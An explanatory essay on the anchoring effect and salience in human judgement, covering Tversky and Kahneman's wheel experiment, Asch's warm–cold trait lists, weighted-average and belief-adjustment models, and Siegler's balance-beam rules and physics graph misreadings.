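# Anchoring: how a first or salient item becomes the reference point for later judgement

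## What an anchor is and how its effect is measured

Anchoring is people's tendency, when judging something uncertain, to stay close to a value they considered early on, even when that value gives little or no information about the answer. That value is the anchor, and the anchoring effect is the shift of a judgement towards it, compared with judgements people make without it or with a different anchor. Psychologists have looked for the effect in answers to general-knowledge questions, in prices and in prison sentences, and other researchers have looked in the published values of physical constants.

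In the experiment that made anchoring famous, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. They then asked whether a quantity, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, was higher or lower than that number, and asked for an estimate of the quantity. The median estimate (half of the answers were above it and half below) was 25% in the group that saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% in the group that saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

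The experimenters had secretly rigged the wheel to stop at 10 or 65, according to a later paper, *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect*. The 1974 article presents the numbers as the outcome of a spin. As far as the participants could tell, the number came from chance and had no bearing on Africa.

"Higher or lower than 65?" is a comparative question, because it asks people to compare the true value with the anchor, and "What is the percentage?" is an absolute question, because it asks for an estimate. Most anchoring experiments since have used this pair. The comparative question ensures that everyone has thought about the anchor before estimating, and makes the anchor salient. Salience is how strongly an item draws attention compared with the others present. For example, Tversky and Kahneman write elsewhere in the article that seeing a house on fire probably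 affects a person's sense of the risk of fire more than reading about a fire in the local paper.

An anchor can come from a person's own partial calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and another saw the same numbers in ascending order. Few people can finish the calculation in that time, so the students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upward from there. The first three numbers multiply to 336 in the descending sequence and 6 in the ascending one. The median estimates were 2,250 for the descending sequence and 512 for the ascending one, both far below the correct answer of 40,320. This is the pattern we would expect if students started from a low partial product and adjusted too little, with the smaller partial product leading to lower estimates.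 The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the experiment recorded only the students' final estimates and not their intermediate steps.

Tversky and Kahneman also applied the idea to probabilities. In a study by Bar-Hillel, people could bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. The chance of that is 0.9 to the seventh power, or 0.48. Most people preferred this bet to a single draw with a 0.50 chance of winning. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 0.52 chance. So most people chose the worse bet both times. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people anchored on the chance of success on one draw (90% or 10%) and kept their estimate for the whole sequence too close to it. This is plausible, but it is weaker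 evidence than the wheel experiment, because it uses anchoring to explain a known bias, whereas the wheel experiment varied the anchor while holding the question constant.

A better test is to measure the same belief in two ways. Tversky and Kahneman had one group name values for 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, choosing each so that they thought the odds were 9 to 1 that the true value lay on one side of it. A second group saw the first group's median values and stated the odds. Without bias, their median answer should also have been 9 to 1, but it was 3 to 1. People who name a distance probably start from their best guess and move outwards too little, while people who name odds may start from even chances, or from the stated value, and again move too little.

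### Lifted weights: attraction and repulsion

The word "anchoring" was in use before Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment. Volkmann published an abstract on "the anchoring of absolute scales" in 1936, and Rogers published a study of "the anchoring of absolute judgments" in 1941. In this research, an anchor was usually a physical thing, such as a weight, used as a reference for judging other things of the same kind.

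Sherif, Taub and Hovland (1958), in *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments*, built on Rogers' procedure to find out when judgements move towards a reference and when they move away from it. Six male students lifted hidden weights of 55, 75, 93, 109, 125 and 141 grams by pulling a cord, and rated each from 1 (lightest) to 6 (heaviest). In the first session, they lifted the weights one at a time. In each of nine later sessions, they lifted an anchor weight, which they were told to call 6, before each weight they rated. The anchor stayed the same within a session and ranged from 141 to 347 grams across sessions. Each student made 3,000 judgements in all.

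With the 141-gram anchor, which equals the heaviest weight in the series, ratings moved up towards the anchor, an effect called assimilation. With anchors far above the series, ratings moved down and bunched at the lower end of the scale, a shift away from the anchor called contrast. Two follow-ups, with four and three students, used anchors at the light end instead. Ratings again moved towards anchors at or just below the lightest weight and away from distant ones, though the contrast was weaker in the first follow-up. Six people is a very small sample by present standards, but each gave many answers, and the pattern held for all of them with minor variation.

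The students may have produced this contrast just by fitting the six categories to a wider range of weights. Someone who has to call a 347-gram weight a 6 has good reason to give a 141-gram weight a lower rating, even if it feels no lighter than before. Ratings alone can't separate a change in what people perceive from a change in how they use the scale, and the same ambiguity arises with numerical anchors.

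In numerical estimation, judgements usually move towards the anchor, which is called assimilation, and distance does not seem to reverse this. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study with 1,968 participants, found larger effects with more extreme anchors. One likely reason the weight experiment differed is that the meaning of a rating such as "6" depended on the anchor, whereas a mile or a percentage point has a meaning before the experiment starts. In a handbook chapter titled *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack define anchoring as "the assimilation of a numeric judgement to a previously considered standard". This definition fits the wheel experiment but leaves out the weight experiment and the possibility that a reference pushes judgements away.

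### The anchoring index

We can't tell from medians alone whether a shift of 20 percentage points is larger or smaller than a shift of 1,200 miles, so Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, proposed a common measure. They asked 156 students at Berkeley to estimate 15 quantities. A calibration group answered without any anchor. The other students first answered a comparative question with either a low or a high anchor.

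Jacowitz and Kahneman took the anchors from the calibration group's own answers. The low anchor was the 15th percentile, the value with 15% of those answers below it, and the high anchor was the 85th. This keeps the anchors about equally extreme from one question to the next, and it means that each anchor lies within the range of guesses that students in the same population actually made. The anchoring index is then:

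anchoring index = (median estimate with high anchor − median estimate with low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means that the two groups gave the same median answer, and an index of 1 means that their medians were as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36, so the gap between the medians was a little over a third of the gap between the anchors.

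In one question, Jacowitz and Kahneman asked for the length of the Mississippi River, with anchors of 70 and 2,000 miles. The median estimates were 300 miles after the low anchor and 1,500 after the high one, so the index is (1,500 − 300) ÷ (2,000 − 70), or 0.62. By this measure, the anchors moved the river estimates considerably more than the wheel moved the United Nations estimates.

The calibration group, which saw no anchor, gave a median estimate of 800 miles for the river. The high anchor was 1,200 miles above that median and raised it by 700 miles, or 58% of the distance to the anchor. The low anchor was 730 miles below and lowered it by 500 miles, or 68% of the distance. Without this group, nobody could tell whether a difference between the high and low groups came from one anchor or both.

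An anchor can also make estimates more accurate. The Mississippi is roughly 2,340 miles long, and students who had first considered 2,000 miles came much closer to that length than students who had considered no number. The index measures how much an anchor influences estimates, but whether that influence makes them less accurate depends on where the anchor lies.

Besides the index, Jacowitz and Kahneman's design lets researchers measure anchoring by finding where each anchored estimate would have ranked among the calibration group's answers. If the anchors had no influence, the typical anchored estimate would rank near the 50th percentile, so its distance from 50 measures the effect. Ranks have no units, so researchers can average results across questions answered in miles, feet and births.

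These measures describe groups, so an index of 0.62 does not mean that each student was 62% anchored. Researchers tested four common ways of scoring how susceptible an individual is to anchoring and found that the scores had very low or zero reliability. A person who followed the anchor closely on some questions did not consistently do so on others.

### Standardised effect size and the Many Labs replication

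Many experiments report their results as a standardised effect size, usually written d or g, which is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of individual answers within the groups. For example, if two groups differ by 10 miles on average and individual answers typically lie 5 miles from their group's mean, d is about 2 and the groups overlap little. If answers typically lie 50 miles from the mean, d is about 0.2 and the difference is hard to see. Schley and Weingarten pooled 2,601 effect sizes in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* and estimated the average difference between high and low anchors at g = 0.825, which counts as large in psychology.

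The anchoring index divides the shift in people's estimates by the distance between the anchors, while a standardised effect size divides it by how much the estimates vary from person to person. The two measures can move in opposite directions, as they did in the best-known replication of anchoring.

*Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports the first Many Labs project, in which teams in several countries tested the same 13 psychological effects on 36 samples totalling 6,344 participants. They tested anchoring with four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions. The high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed significantly, in the expected direction, on all four questions in all 36 samples. Two of the project's other effects, both concerning subtle exposure to symbols such as a flag, failed to replicate.

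The effect sizes for anchoring ranged from 1.17 to 2.42, compared with 0.93 in the original study. Klein and colleagues concluded that the original study had underestimated the effect, but the raw estimates suggest the opposite.

| Quantity | Low and high anchor | Medians in Jacowitz and Kahneman | Index | Means in Klein and colleagues | Same ratio, from means | d in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
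| Babies born per day in the US | 100 and 50,000 | 1,000 and 40,000 | 0.78 | 3,200 and 26,700 | 0.47 | 2.42 |
| Height of Mount Everest (feet) | 2,000 and 45,500 | 8,000 and 42,550 | 0.79 | 11,800 and 34,500 | 0.52 | 2.23 |
| Population of Chicago | 200,000 and 5 million | 600,000 and 5.05 million | 0.93 | 1.03 million and 3.00 million | 0.41 | 1.79 |
| San Francisco to New York (miles) | 1,500 and 6,000 | 2,600 and 4,000 | 0.31 | 2,850 and 3,990 | 0.25 | 1.17 |

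On every question, the two groups were closer together in the replication than in the original. The comparison is rough because it compares medians with means, but for the first three questions the difference between the studies is too large to dismiss for that reason.

The smaller shift has the larger effect size partly because 0.93 and 2.42 were calculated differently. The 0.93 is an average over all 15 questions in the original study, not just these four. It was converted to d from a correlation between which anchor people saw and what they answered (a d of 0.93 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42). The original design also differed from the replication's, which simply compared two random groups.

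The effect size d also depends on how widely individual answers spread. In the replication, the two Everest groups differed by 22,700 feet, and the d of 2.23 implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 10,200 feet. If the standard deviation had been 24,400 feet, the same difference would have given a d of 0.93.

A change in wording gives good reason to expect a small spread. Jacowitz and Kahneman asked whether the true value was above or below the anchor, while Klein and colleagues told people which it was, for instance that Chicago has more than 200,000 inhabitants, or fewer than 5 million. In the original study, the median answer after the high anchor was 5.05 million, so at least half of those students thought Chicago was bigger than the anchor. Someone who has just read that the population is below 5 million can't sensibly give such an answer. The new wording therefore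 removes the highest answers, which probably reduced both the shift and the spread. Answers to the anchoring questions were also erratic enough that the team revised its planned analysis, and the final comparisons include between 5,284 and 5,627 of the 6,344 people. If the missing answers were mostly extreme, leaving them out narrowed the spread further.

The replication is strong evidence that the effect exists and appears in many places, but poor evidence that it is larger than Jacowitz and Kahneman thought. The new wording also gave people a true fact about the answer, which the wheel of fortune did not, and using a true fact is not obviously a mistake.

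### One input among several, or the place where thinking starts

There are three most influential explanations of anchoring. According to insufficient adjustment, people start at the anchor and move away from it, but stop too early. According to selective accessibility, testing the anchor as a possible answer brings to mind facts that fit it. According to scale distortion, the anchor changes how people use the units of the answer without changing their beliefs about the object.

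Behind these lies a more basic question about how one item comes to dominate a judgement. It might be one input among several that simply gets too much weight, where weight means the share of the final judgement that the item determines. With an anchor and a person's own unanchored estimate as the only inputs, the judgement is a weighted average:

estimate = w × anchor + (1 − w) × own estimate

If the weight w and people's own estimate are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves only w times the distance between the anchors, so the anchoring index equals w. For the wheel, w is 0.36 and the implied own estimate is about 34%. For the Mississippi, w is 0.62 and the implied own estimate is about 680 miles, whereas the calibration group's median was 800. The model fits closely but not exactly, which agrees with the finding that the low anchor had a somewhat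 stronger effect than the high one.

Alternatively, the item might be the place where reasoning starts. Someone who saw the wheel stop at 65 starts there and moves 64% of the way to their own estimate of 34, which gives 45, while someone who saw 10 moves 64% of the way from 10 to 34 and answers 25. These answers are the same as before because starting at the anchor and covering a share (1 − w) of the distance to one's own estimate is algebraically the same as taking the weighted average.

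Final estimates of this kind therefore can't show which process produced them, however many people take part, but other evidence can. The order of the inputs makes no difference in a plain weighted average, whereas a starting point has to come first. The students at the blackboard gave different answers when the same eight numbers were in a different order. People who start at an anchor and move away should also get further if they have more time or a better reason to keep going. But an item that is merely salient might dominate without coming first. The cases that follow test whether too much weight and a bad starting point are the same thing, beginning with lists of personality traits, where every item is visible and some still count for more than others.

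## Lists of traits and competing numbers: how one item comes to outweigh the rest

In *Forming Impressions of Personality*, Asch (1946) changed much of what people concluded from a description of a person by changing a single word. They heard the full description before judging, so they had no need to start from any one item.

Asch read short lists of traits to college students and told them the traits belonged to one person. He read each list twice, pausing about five seconds between words. The students wrote a few sentences about the person, then chose the word that fitted better from each of 18 pairs of opposites, such as generous and ungenerous. None of the 18 positive words was on the list, so each choice was an inference.

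### Warm, cold, polite and blunt

One group of 90 students heard "intelligent, skillful, industrious, warm, determined, practical, cautious". Another group of 76 heard the same list with "cold" in place of "warm". As a control, Asch read the list to two smaller groups with "polite" or "blunt" in that position. These are the percentages that chose some of the positive words:

| Inferred trait | Warm (90 people) | Cold (76) | Polite (19) | Blunt (26) |
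|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 91% | 8% | 56% | 58% |
| Good-natured | 94% | 17% | 87% | 56% |
| Humorous | 77% | 13% | 71% | 48% |
| Popular | 84% | 28% | 94% | 56% |
| Reliable | 94% | 99% | 95% | 100% |
| Honest | 98% | 94% | 87% | 100% |

Replacing "warm" with "cold" cut the share of students who thought the person generous by 83 percentage points. Replacing "polite" with "blunt" left that share almost unchanged, but it cut the share who thought the person popular by 38 points, and Asch called the effects of this swap substantial. Neither swap made much difference to how many students thought the person reliable.

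Asch reported no significance tests. *The Significance of Impression Formation*, a post on the blog Psychology in Action, later applied them to his percentages and found significant differences on 12 of the 18 traits for warm and cold, but on only three for polite and blunt. That comparison exaggerates the contrast, because the polite and blunt groups were about a quarter the size of the warm and cold groups. The 23-point gap in "humorous" between polite and blunt was not significant, but would have been in groups as large as those for warm and cold.

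Asch called traits like "warm" and "cold" central, and traits like "polite" and "blunt" peripheral. He thought a central trait not only counts for more but also changes what the other traits mean. In his view, a cold person's intelligence is a different quality from a warm person's, so "intelligent" has no fixed meaning that a listener could add to the other traits.

Solomon Asch thought that no trait is central in every list. When he put "warm" in the list "obedient, weak, shallow, warm, unambitious, vain", students ranked it low in importance, and one described it as "a dog-like affection rather than a bright friendliness". When "warm" appeared with traits such as "shrewd" and "unscrupulous", most students took the warmth for an act.

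For a more direct test, Asch read "kind, wise, honest, calm, strong" to 38 students and "cruel, shrewd, unscrupulous, calm, strong" to 41, and asked for synonyms. Only the first group offered words like "fearless" and "helpful" for "strong", and only the second offered words like "ruthless" and "overbearing". The other traits may have changed what "strong" meant to the students, but their answers don't establish this, because Asch had asked them to describe *this person* in other words. A student who knows that the person is cruel may write "ruthless" because it suits the person, while understanding "strong" as everybody else does.

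Asch left the trait out and read the six remaining words to 56 students, adding "warm" and "cold" to the pairs they chose from. The 23 who judged the person warm made almost the same other choices as the students who had heard the word "warm". So an item can shape a judgement even when people supply it themselves.

The effect also appears outside word lists. In *Warm-Cold Variable in First Impressions*, Kelley (1950) gave 55 male students a written introduction that described a visiting instructor they had never met as either "warm" or "cold". They then watched the same man teach, and those who had read "warm" rated him more favourably.

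### What the replication confirmed

Asch tested whole classes, so differences between classes may have contributed to his results. Nauts, Langer and colleagues (2014), in an article also titled *Forming Impressions of Personality*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning each of 1,023 online participants to one of seven lists. They repeated Asch's experiments on "warm" and "cold", on "polite" and "blunt", and on "warm" among weak traits.

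Each written description's favourability score was its number of positive words minus its number of negative words. Asch's contrast held up on this measure. The average score was 3.24 for the "warm" list and 1.77 for the "cold" list, but swapping "polite" for "blunt" made no detectable difference.

Nauts and colleagues did not find a "primacy of warmth", the idea that warmth shapes impressions more than competence does, though many textbooks credit Asch with showing it. When they asked people which trait on the "warm" list had mattered most, 19.5% put "warm" first and 55.3% put "intelligent" first. With seven traits, chance would give each about 14%. Opinion on "cold" was split, with 30.0% ranking it first and 29.2% ranking it last. An independent coder read a random sample of the descriptions and found no reference to warmth or coldness in 54% of those about the "warm" person.

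Asch never claimed that warmth came first. In his own data, only 6 of 42 students ranked "warm" highest, exactly the number expected by chance. The replication also supported his view of context, since no more than 8% of people ranked "warm" or "cold" first when the other traits were weak.

People ranked "intelligent" well above "warm", and it may have mattered more even though "warm" was the word that changed the descriptions. Both groups in these experiments heard "intelligent", and a shared trait can't produce a difference between them, however much it counts. Nauts and colleagues also point out that people may be poor judges of what influenced them, so the rankings may not show how much weight each trait carried.

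### The same results from an average

Nauts and colleagues note that other psychologists found simpler explanations for Asch's data. One of these psychologists, Norman Anderson, treated an impression as a weighted average:

judgement = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the values of the traits on the scale people are using, such as likeability from 0 to 100, and w₁ to wₙ are their weights. The initial impression, s₀, is how people would rate a stranger before hearing anything about them, and w₀ is its weight. Each trait's share of the judgement is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

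Suppose the initial impression is 50, each good trait is worth 80, and every weight is 1. One good trait gives a judgement of (50 + 80) ÷ 2 = 65, two give 70, and four give 74. More evidence of the same kind makes the judgement more extreme because the initial impression has a smaller share, but the judgement never passes 80. Adding a mildly good trait, worth 60, to two good ones lowers the judgement from 70 to 67.5. If people simply added up the good points, the judgement would rise.

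Swapping one trait for another changes the judgement by:

change = share of that trait × (value of the old word − value of the new word)

This matters for Asch's control. Suppose "warm" is worth 90 and "cold" 20, while "polite" is worth 75 and "blunt" 45 (again invented numbers). If seven traits and an initial impression all have equal weight, each has a share of one eighth. Replacing "warm" with "cold" then lowers the judgement by 70 ÷ 8 = 8.75 points, and replacing "polite" with "blunt" lowers it by 30 ÷ 8 = 3.75. The first swap has more than twice the effect of the second, even though every trait has the same weight. So we can't tell from Asch's comparison whether "warm" and "cold" have a large weight or are just very far apart in value.

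Asch argued against any account in which a good trait simply improves the whole impression. "Warm" made the person seem more generous but no more reliable, which he took to mean that the content of the traits shaped the impression, rather than a general positive effect. An averaging account can still explain this if a word has a separate value for each quality people judge, since warmth is good evidence of generosity but little evidence of reliability.

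The results for "warm" among weak traits are harder for averaging to explain. If a trait's weight never changed, "warm" should not have dropped to the bottom of the rankings when the other traits changed. Averaging can account for the drop if a trait's weight depends on the other traits in the list, but then the formula needs a rule for setting the weights. Without one, it fits any result equally well. I think the two accounts are closer than they look. Both need context to decide how much a trait counts, but they differ over whether context also changes what the word means.

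### The same list backwards

Changing the order of the traits is a sharper test, since order makes no difference in a plain weighted average. Asch read "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious" to 34 students and the same six words in reverse to 24. Most students described an able person with some shortcomings when "intelligent" came first, and someone whose problems got in the way of their abilities when "envious" came first. This is a primacy effect, in which early items count for more than late ones. In a recency effect, late items count for more.

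When Asch read both versions to a further 24 students, 14 said their impression had changed and 10 said it had not. Some of the 10 explained that they had waited until the end of the list to make up their minds. The effect may be modest. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists work by Sullivan (2018) that found support for a small primacy effect.

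Asch argued that the opening words set a direction, and listeners fit later words to it if they can. "Critical" sounds like good judgement in someone intelligent and like spite in someone envious. To test this, he read the first three words to 52 students as a description of one person and the last three as a description of another, then revealed that both lists described the same person. Thirty-two of them had difficulty combining the traits, mostly because the two halves seemed to contradict each other. Among 24 students who had heard all six words as one description, only nine reported difficulty, and only two of those nine mentioned a contradiction.

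This result favours Asch, because combining the halves should have been easy if listeners only averaged values. But the 52 students had also written a sketch of each supposed person, and this written commitment may have made the halves harder to reconcile. *Sequential information processing in persuasion* proposes that people similarly interpret later arguments in line with the first, unless the difference is too great, in which case the first makes the later ones look more opposed. The lifted weights produced the same two outcomes, assimilation and contrast.

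### Updating one item at a time

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) explains order effects without any change of meaning. People hold a current belief, which serves as the anchor, and each new item moves it. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* gives the general form, which in words is:

new belief = current belief + w × (value of the new item − reference point)

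When people estimate a quantity or judge how likeable someone is, their reference point is their current belief. Each item moves that belief a fraction w of the way toward the value the item indicates.

Take a list of three traits with invented likeability values: intelligent (90), impulsive (50) and envious (20). Suppose the listener starts with the first value, 90, and adjusts from there.

| Fraction of the gap closed | Intelligent first | Envious first | Which end of the list wins |
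|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 each time | 90 → 70 → 45 | 20 → 35 → 62.5 | Last |
| 0.2 each time | 90 → 82 → 69.6 | 20 → 26 → 38.8 | First |
| 1/2, then 1/3 | 90 → 70 → 53.3 | 20 → 35 → 53.3 | Neither |

With a fraction of 0.5, the last word determines half of the final judgement and the other two determine a quarter each. With a fraction of 0.2, the first word determines 64%, the second 16% and the last 20%. In general, with a fraction of w, the first of three words has a share of (1 − w)² and the last has a share of w, so the first has the largest share whenever w is below about 0.38. In a list of six, like Asch's, five adjustments reduce the first word's share, so it outweighs the last only if w is below about 0.25.

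The bottom row of the table is an ordinary average. To get it, the listener has to adjust less with each word, by a half and then a third, because each new word is a smaller part of the evidence so far. The listener will favour the beginning of the list if the adjustments shrink faster than this, and the end if they shrink more slowly.

As with a single anchor, giving the first trait too much weight is equivalent to adjusting too little for the later ones. But coming first does not guarantee that a trait will outweigh the rest. A listener who starts at "intelligent" and moves halfway toward each new trait ends up closer to "envious", the last trait.

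When evidence counts for or against a claim, the model sets the reference point at zero and adds a contrast effect. *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* (Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues) describes this as the same piece of contrary evidence moving a larger anchor more than a smaller one. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) adds that supporting evidence strengthens a strong belief less than a weak one.

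Suppose someone starts with a belief of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A favourable item moves the belief halfway to 1, and an unfavourable item moves it halfway to 0. If the favourable item comes first, the belief rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. If the unfavourable item comes first, the belief falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. The last item has the larger effect in both orders because the first item has left the belief more room to move in the opposite direction.

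The order of two favourable items does not matter. If one closes half of the remaining distance to 1 and the other closes a fifth, the belief ends at 0.8 in either order. The model therefore predicts a recency effect for mixed evidence and no order effect when all of the evidence points the same way.

*Order effects in belief updating* tested these predictions.

*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports a recency effect, in which later items carry more weight, when the evidence was mixed. The effect was stronger when the items differed more in value, and it persisted even after training meant to help participants with the task.

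These results seem to contradict Asch, whose mixed lists produced primacy. Hogarth and Einhorn attribute the difference to when people respond. If people give a new judgement after every item, they adjust each time and the last item has more influence. If they judge a short, simple list only once, at the end, as Asch's students did, they tend to anchor on the opening and make a single adjustment for everything that followed.

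### Two anchors in one question

Most anchoring experiments give each person a single number, so they can't show how anchors compete. *Judgment in the presence of multiple conflicting anchors* (2025) reports three experiments in which some people were given both a low and a high anchor before estimating. Their estimates fell between those of people given only the low anchor and those of people given only the high one, and whichever anchor came first had more influence.

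A weighted average can reproduce this pattern. Suppose someone whose own estimate is 34 sees both wheel-of-fortune anchors, 10 and 65. With invented weights of 0.4 for the first anchor, 0.2 for the second and 0.4 for their own estimate, they would answer about 31 if they saw 10 first and about 42 if they saw 65 first. Both answers lie between the 25 and 45 that Tversky and Kahneman's participants gave after seeing one anchor. But the formula doesn't explain why the first anchor should get twice the weight of the second.

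In the second experiment, the first anchor had the same advantage whether or not the anchors were plausible answers. This makes it less likely that people were sensibly treating the first number as a hint, since an implausible number is a poor hint in any position.

In the third experiment, people did a distracting task after each anchor, and the first anchor's advantage was no longer statistically significant. A small advantage may have gone undetected. Still, the result counts against the idea that being first is enough to give an anchor more influence, because the distracting task did not change the order of the anchors.

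One possible reason is that people who are still thinking about the first number take in less of the second. An unrelated task in between would then let them consider the second number properly. Another possible reason is that, if selective accessibility is right, facts that fit the first anchor are still easy to recall when the second arrives and affect how people test it. A distraction would give those facts time to fade. Forgetting alone can't fully explain the result, since the second anchor is more recent and should be easier to remember.

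Changing when people are distracted would help to separate these possibilities. If the first anchor has more influence because it draws attention away from the second, a distracting task given after both anchors would come too late to matter. But the task should weaken the first anchor's influence if that influence comes from facts that it brought to mind and that are still available when people make their estimate.

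## The balance beam and other physics questions: judging by the quantity that stands out

A balance beam problem has a correct answer, unlike Asch's task, where nobody can show that students relied too much on the word "warm" when forming an impression of a person. The beam pivots on a central support, and people hang equal weights on pegs spaced evenly along both sides. The turning effect on each side is the number of weights times their distance from the support, and the side with the larger product goes down.

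Suppose three weights hang on the second peg on the left and two on the fourth peg on the right. The turning effects are 3 × 2 = 6 and 2 × 4 = 8, so the right side goes down. Many children predict that the left side will go down because it has more weights.

### Siegler's four rules

The psychologist Robert Siegler began publishing studies of this mistake in 1976. He held the beam still and asked children whether the left side would go down, the right side would go down, or the beam would balance. He proposed that each child's predictions follow one of four rules:

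- Rule I: the side with more weights goes down. If the numbers are equal, the beam balances.
- Rule II: the side with more weights goes down. If the numbers are equal, the side with the greater distance goes down.
- Rule III: weight and distance both count. If one side has more weights and the other has the greater distance, the child guesses.
- Rule IV: the side with the larger product of weight and distance goes down.

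In *Rule transition on the balance scale task*, Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser treat a child's move from one rule to the next as a change in what the child believes about the beam.

Siegler gave children problems on which the rules lead to different answers, so he could tell which rule they used without relying on their explanations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers each rule predicts, assuming a guess among the three possible answers is right a third of the time.

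| Problem | Example (weights × distance) | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, equal distances | 3 × 2 and 3 × 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unequal weights, equal distances | 3 × 2 and 2 × 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Equal weights, unequal distances | 3 × 2 and 3 × 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict, side with more weights goes down | 3 × 3 and 2 × 4 | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
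| Conflict, side with greater distance goes down | 3 × 2 and 2 × 4 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict, beam balances | 3 × 2 and 2 × 3 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |

Children who move from Rule II to Rule III should do worse on the problems in the fourth row, even though they understand more about the beam. They start guessing on problems they used to get right for a bad reason. Siegler found that older children did do worse on these problems than younger children. This is good evidence for the rules, since a general improvement with age would have raised scores on every kind of problem.

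In his first experiment, about nine in ten participants, aged 5 to 17, gave answers that fitted one of the rules. Most five-year-olds used Rule I, and most nine-year-olds used Rule II or III. Rule III was the most common at 13 and 17, and few people of any age used Rule IV.

The choice of problems affects which rule a child appears to use. Some children add weight and distance instead of multiplying them, and they get the opening example right because 3 + 2 is less than 2 + 4. Adding gives the wrong answer when three weights on the third peg hang against one weight on the sixth, because the products are 9 and 6 but the sums are 6 and 7. Later researchers included both kinds of problem to distinguish children who add from those who multiply. *The development of children's rule use on the balance scale task* (2002) reports that children of different ages use different rules, though not all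 use a rule consistently.

Rule I is an extreme case of overweighting. In a milder case, a child might exaggerate the importance of weight, for instance by squaring the number of weights before multiplying by distance. In the opening example, this child gets 9 × 2 = 18 for the left and 4 × 4 = 16 for the right, and wrongly picks the left. If the right-hand weights are moved out by one peg, the right becomes 4 × 5 = 20 and the child switches to it. A child using Rule I would pick the left however far out the right-hand weights were.

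### Teaching children to notice distance

Siegler next let five-year-olds and eight-year-olds who all used Rule I see what the beam did on conflict problems. Many of the eight-year-olds moved on to a better rule, but the five-year-olds did not. Both groups had made the same predictions and seen the same evidence, so something else had to explain why only the older children learned from it.

To find out what the children encoded, or took in and stored, he showed them an arrangement for a few seconds, hid it, and asked them to rebuild it on an empty beam. The eight-year-olds remembered both the number of weights and the pegs reasonably well. The five-year-olds were much better at the number of weights than at the pegs. They seem to have hardly encoded distance, so they could not learn from the evidence that it mattered.

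Siegler then taught five-year-olds to count the pegs as well as the weights. Their memory for distance improved a great deal, but they went on predicting by Rule I. They then saw the results of conflict problems, and many progressed to a better rule. So the children needed both to notice distance and to see evidence that it affected the beam.

### Where two lines cross

Students who have taken physics courses make mistakes that look similar, and researchers can test separately whether they know the physics. In one well-known question, as worded in *Exploring how interventions aligned with dual process theories support student reasoning* (2024), students see a graph of position against time for two cars and say at which of three labelled times the cars have the same speed. A car's speed is the slope of its line, so the answer is time A, when the two lines have the same slope. Many students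 choose time B, when the lines cross and the cars have the same position.

*Exploring and supporting student reasoning in physics by leveraging dual-process theories* (Speirs, Stetzer and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which Andrew Heckler showed students this graph and another with two parallel lines. For the graph with crossing lines, 60% correctly chose time A and 40% chose the crossing. For the parallel lines, 90% correctly answered that the speeds were the same at all times.

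Kellar (2025), in *Helping Students Recognize and Resolve Reasoning Inconsistencies*, gives a strong argument that the 40% do not hold a fixed misconception that the height of the line gives the speed. If they did, they should have answered "never" for the parallel lines, which are never at the same height, but almost none of them did. This is weaker evidence that they know about slopes, because parallel lines look alike in every respect except height, and a student could answer correctly from a vague sense that they match.

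Speirs and colleagues call the crossing a salient distracting feature, meaning one that draws attention away from the rest of the question, is easy to process and suggests a wrong line of reasoning. Speirs and Sandlin (2025), in *Using Eye-tracking to Study Intuitive Reasoning on a Kinematics Graph Tasks*, tested the claim about attention by recording the eye movements of 63 students. Once they turned to the graph, 56 of them looked at the crossing first, and only three looked first at the place where the slopes matched. All 15 students who answered correctly had looked at the crossing first, so doing so did not always lead to the wrong answer. The crossing's position may explain some of these first looks, because it was at the middle of the three labelled times and people tend to look at the middle of a picture.

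Before the main question, these students had answered two easier ones about when a single car was moving fastest. Of the 25 who got both right, 11 still got the crossing-lines question wrong. These 11 looked at the crossing longer than students who had got everything wrong. Speirs and Sandlin interpret this as a conflict between the answer suggested by the crossing and what the students knew about slopes. A simpler explanation is that students who knew more spent longer on the question as a whole.

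This interpretation is based on a dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic process and a slow, deliberate one. The fast process produces a first answer from whatever in the question seems relevant. If that answer feels right, the person may give it without checking. If they do use the slow process, they check whether the first answer is good enough and consider an alternative only if it is not. Checking can therefore turn into a search for reasons to keep the first answer.

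Speirs and colleagues tested whether students chose the crossing because they lacked the relevant facts. They gave some students a list of true statements from which to build an explanation, including that velocity is the slope of a position–time graph and that the slopes are the same at time A. If missing facts were the reason, fewer students should have chosen the crossing when given the list, but 29% chose it with the list and 30% without. Correct answers rose from 44% to 57%, mainly because fewer students answered "never".

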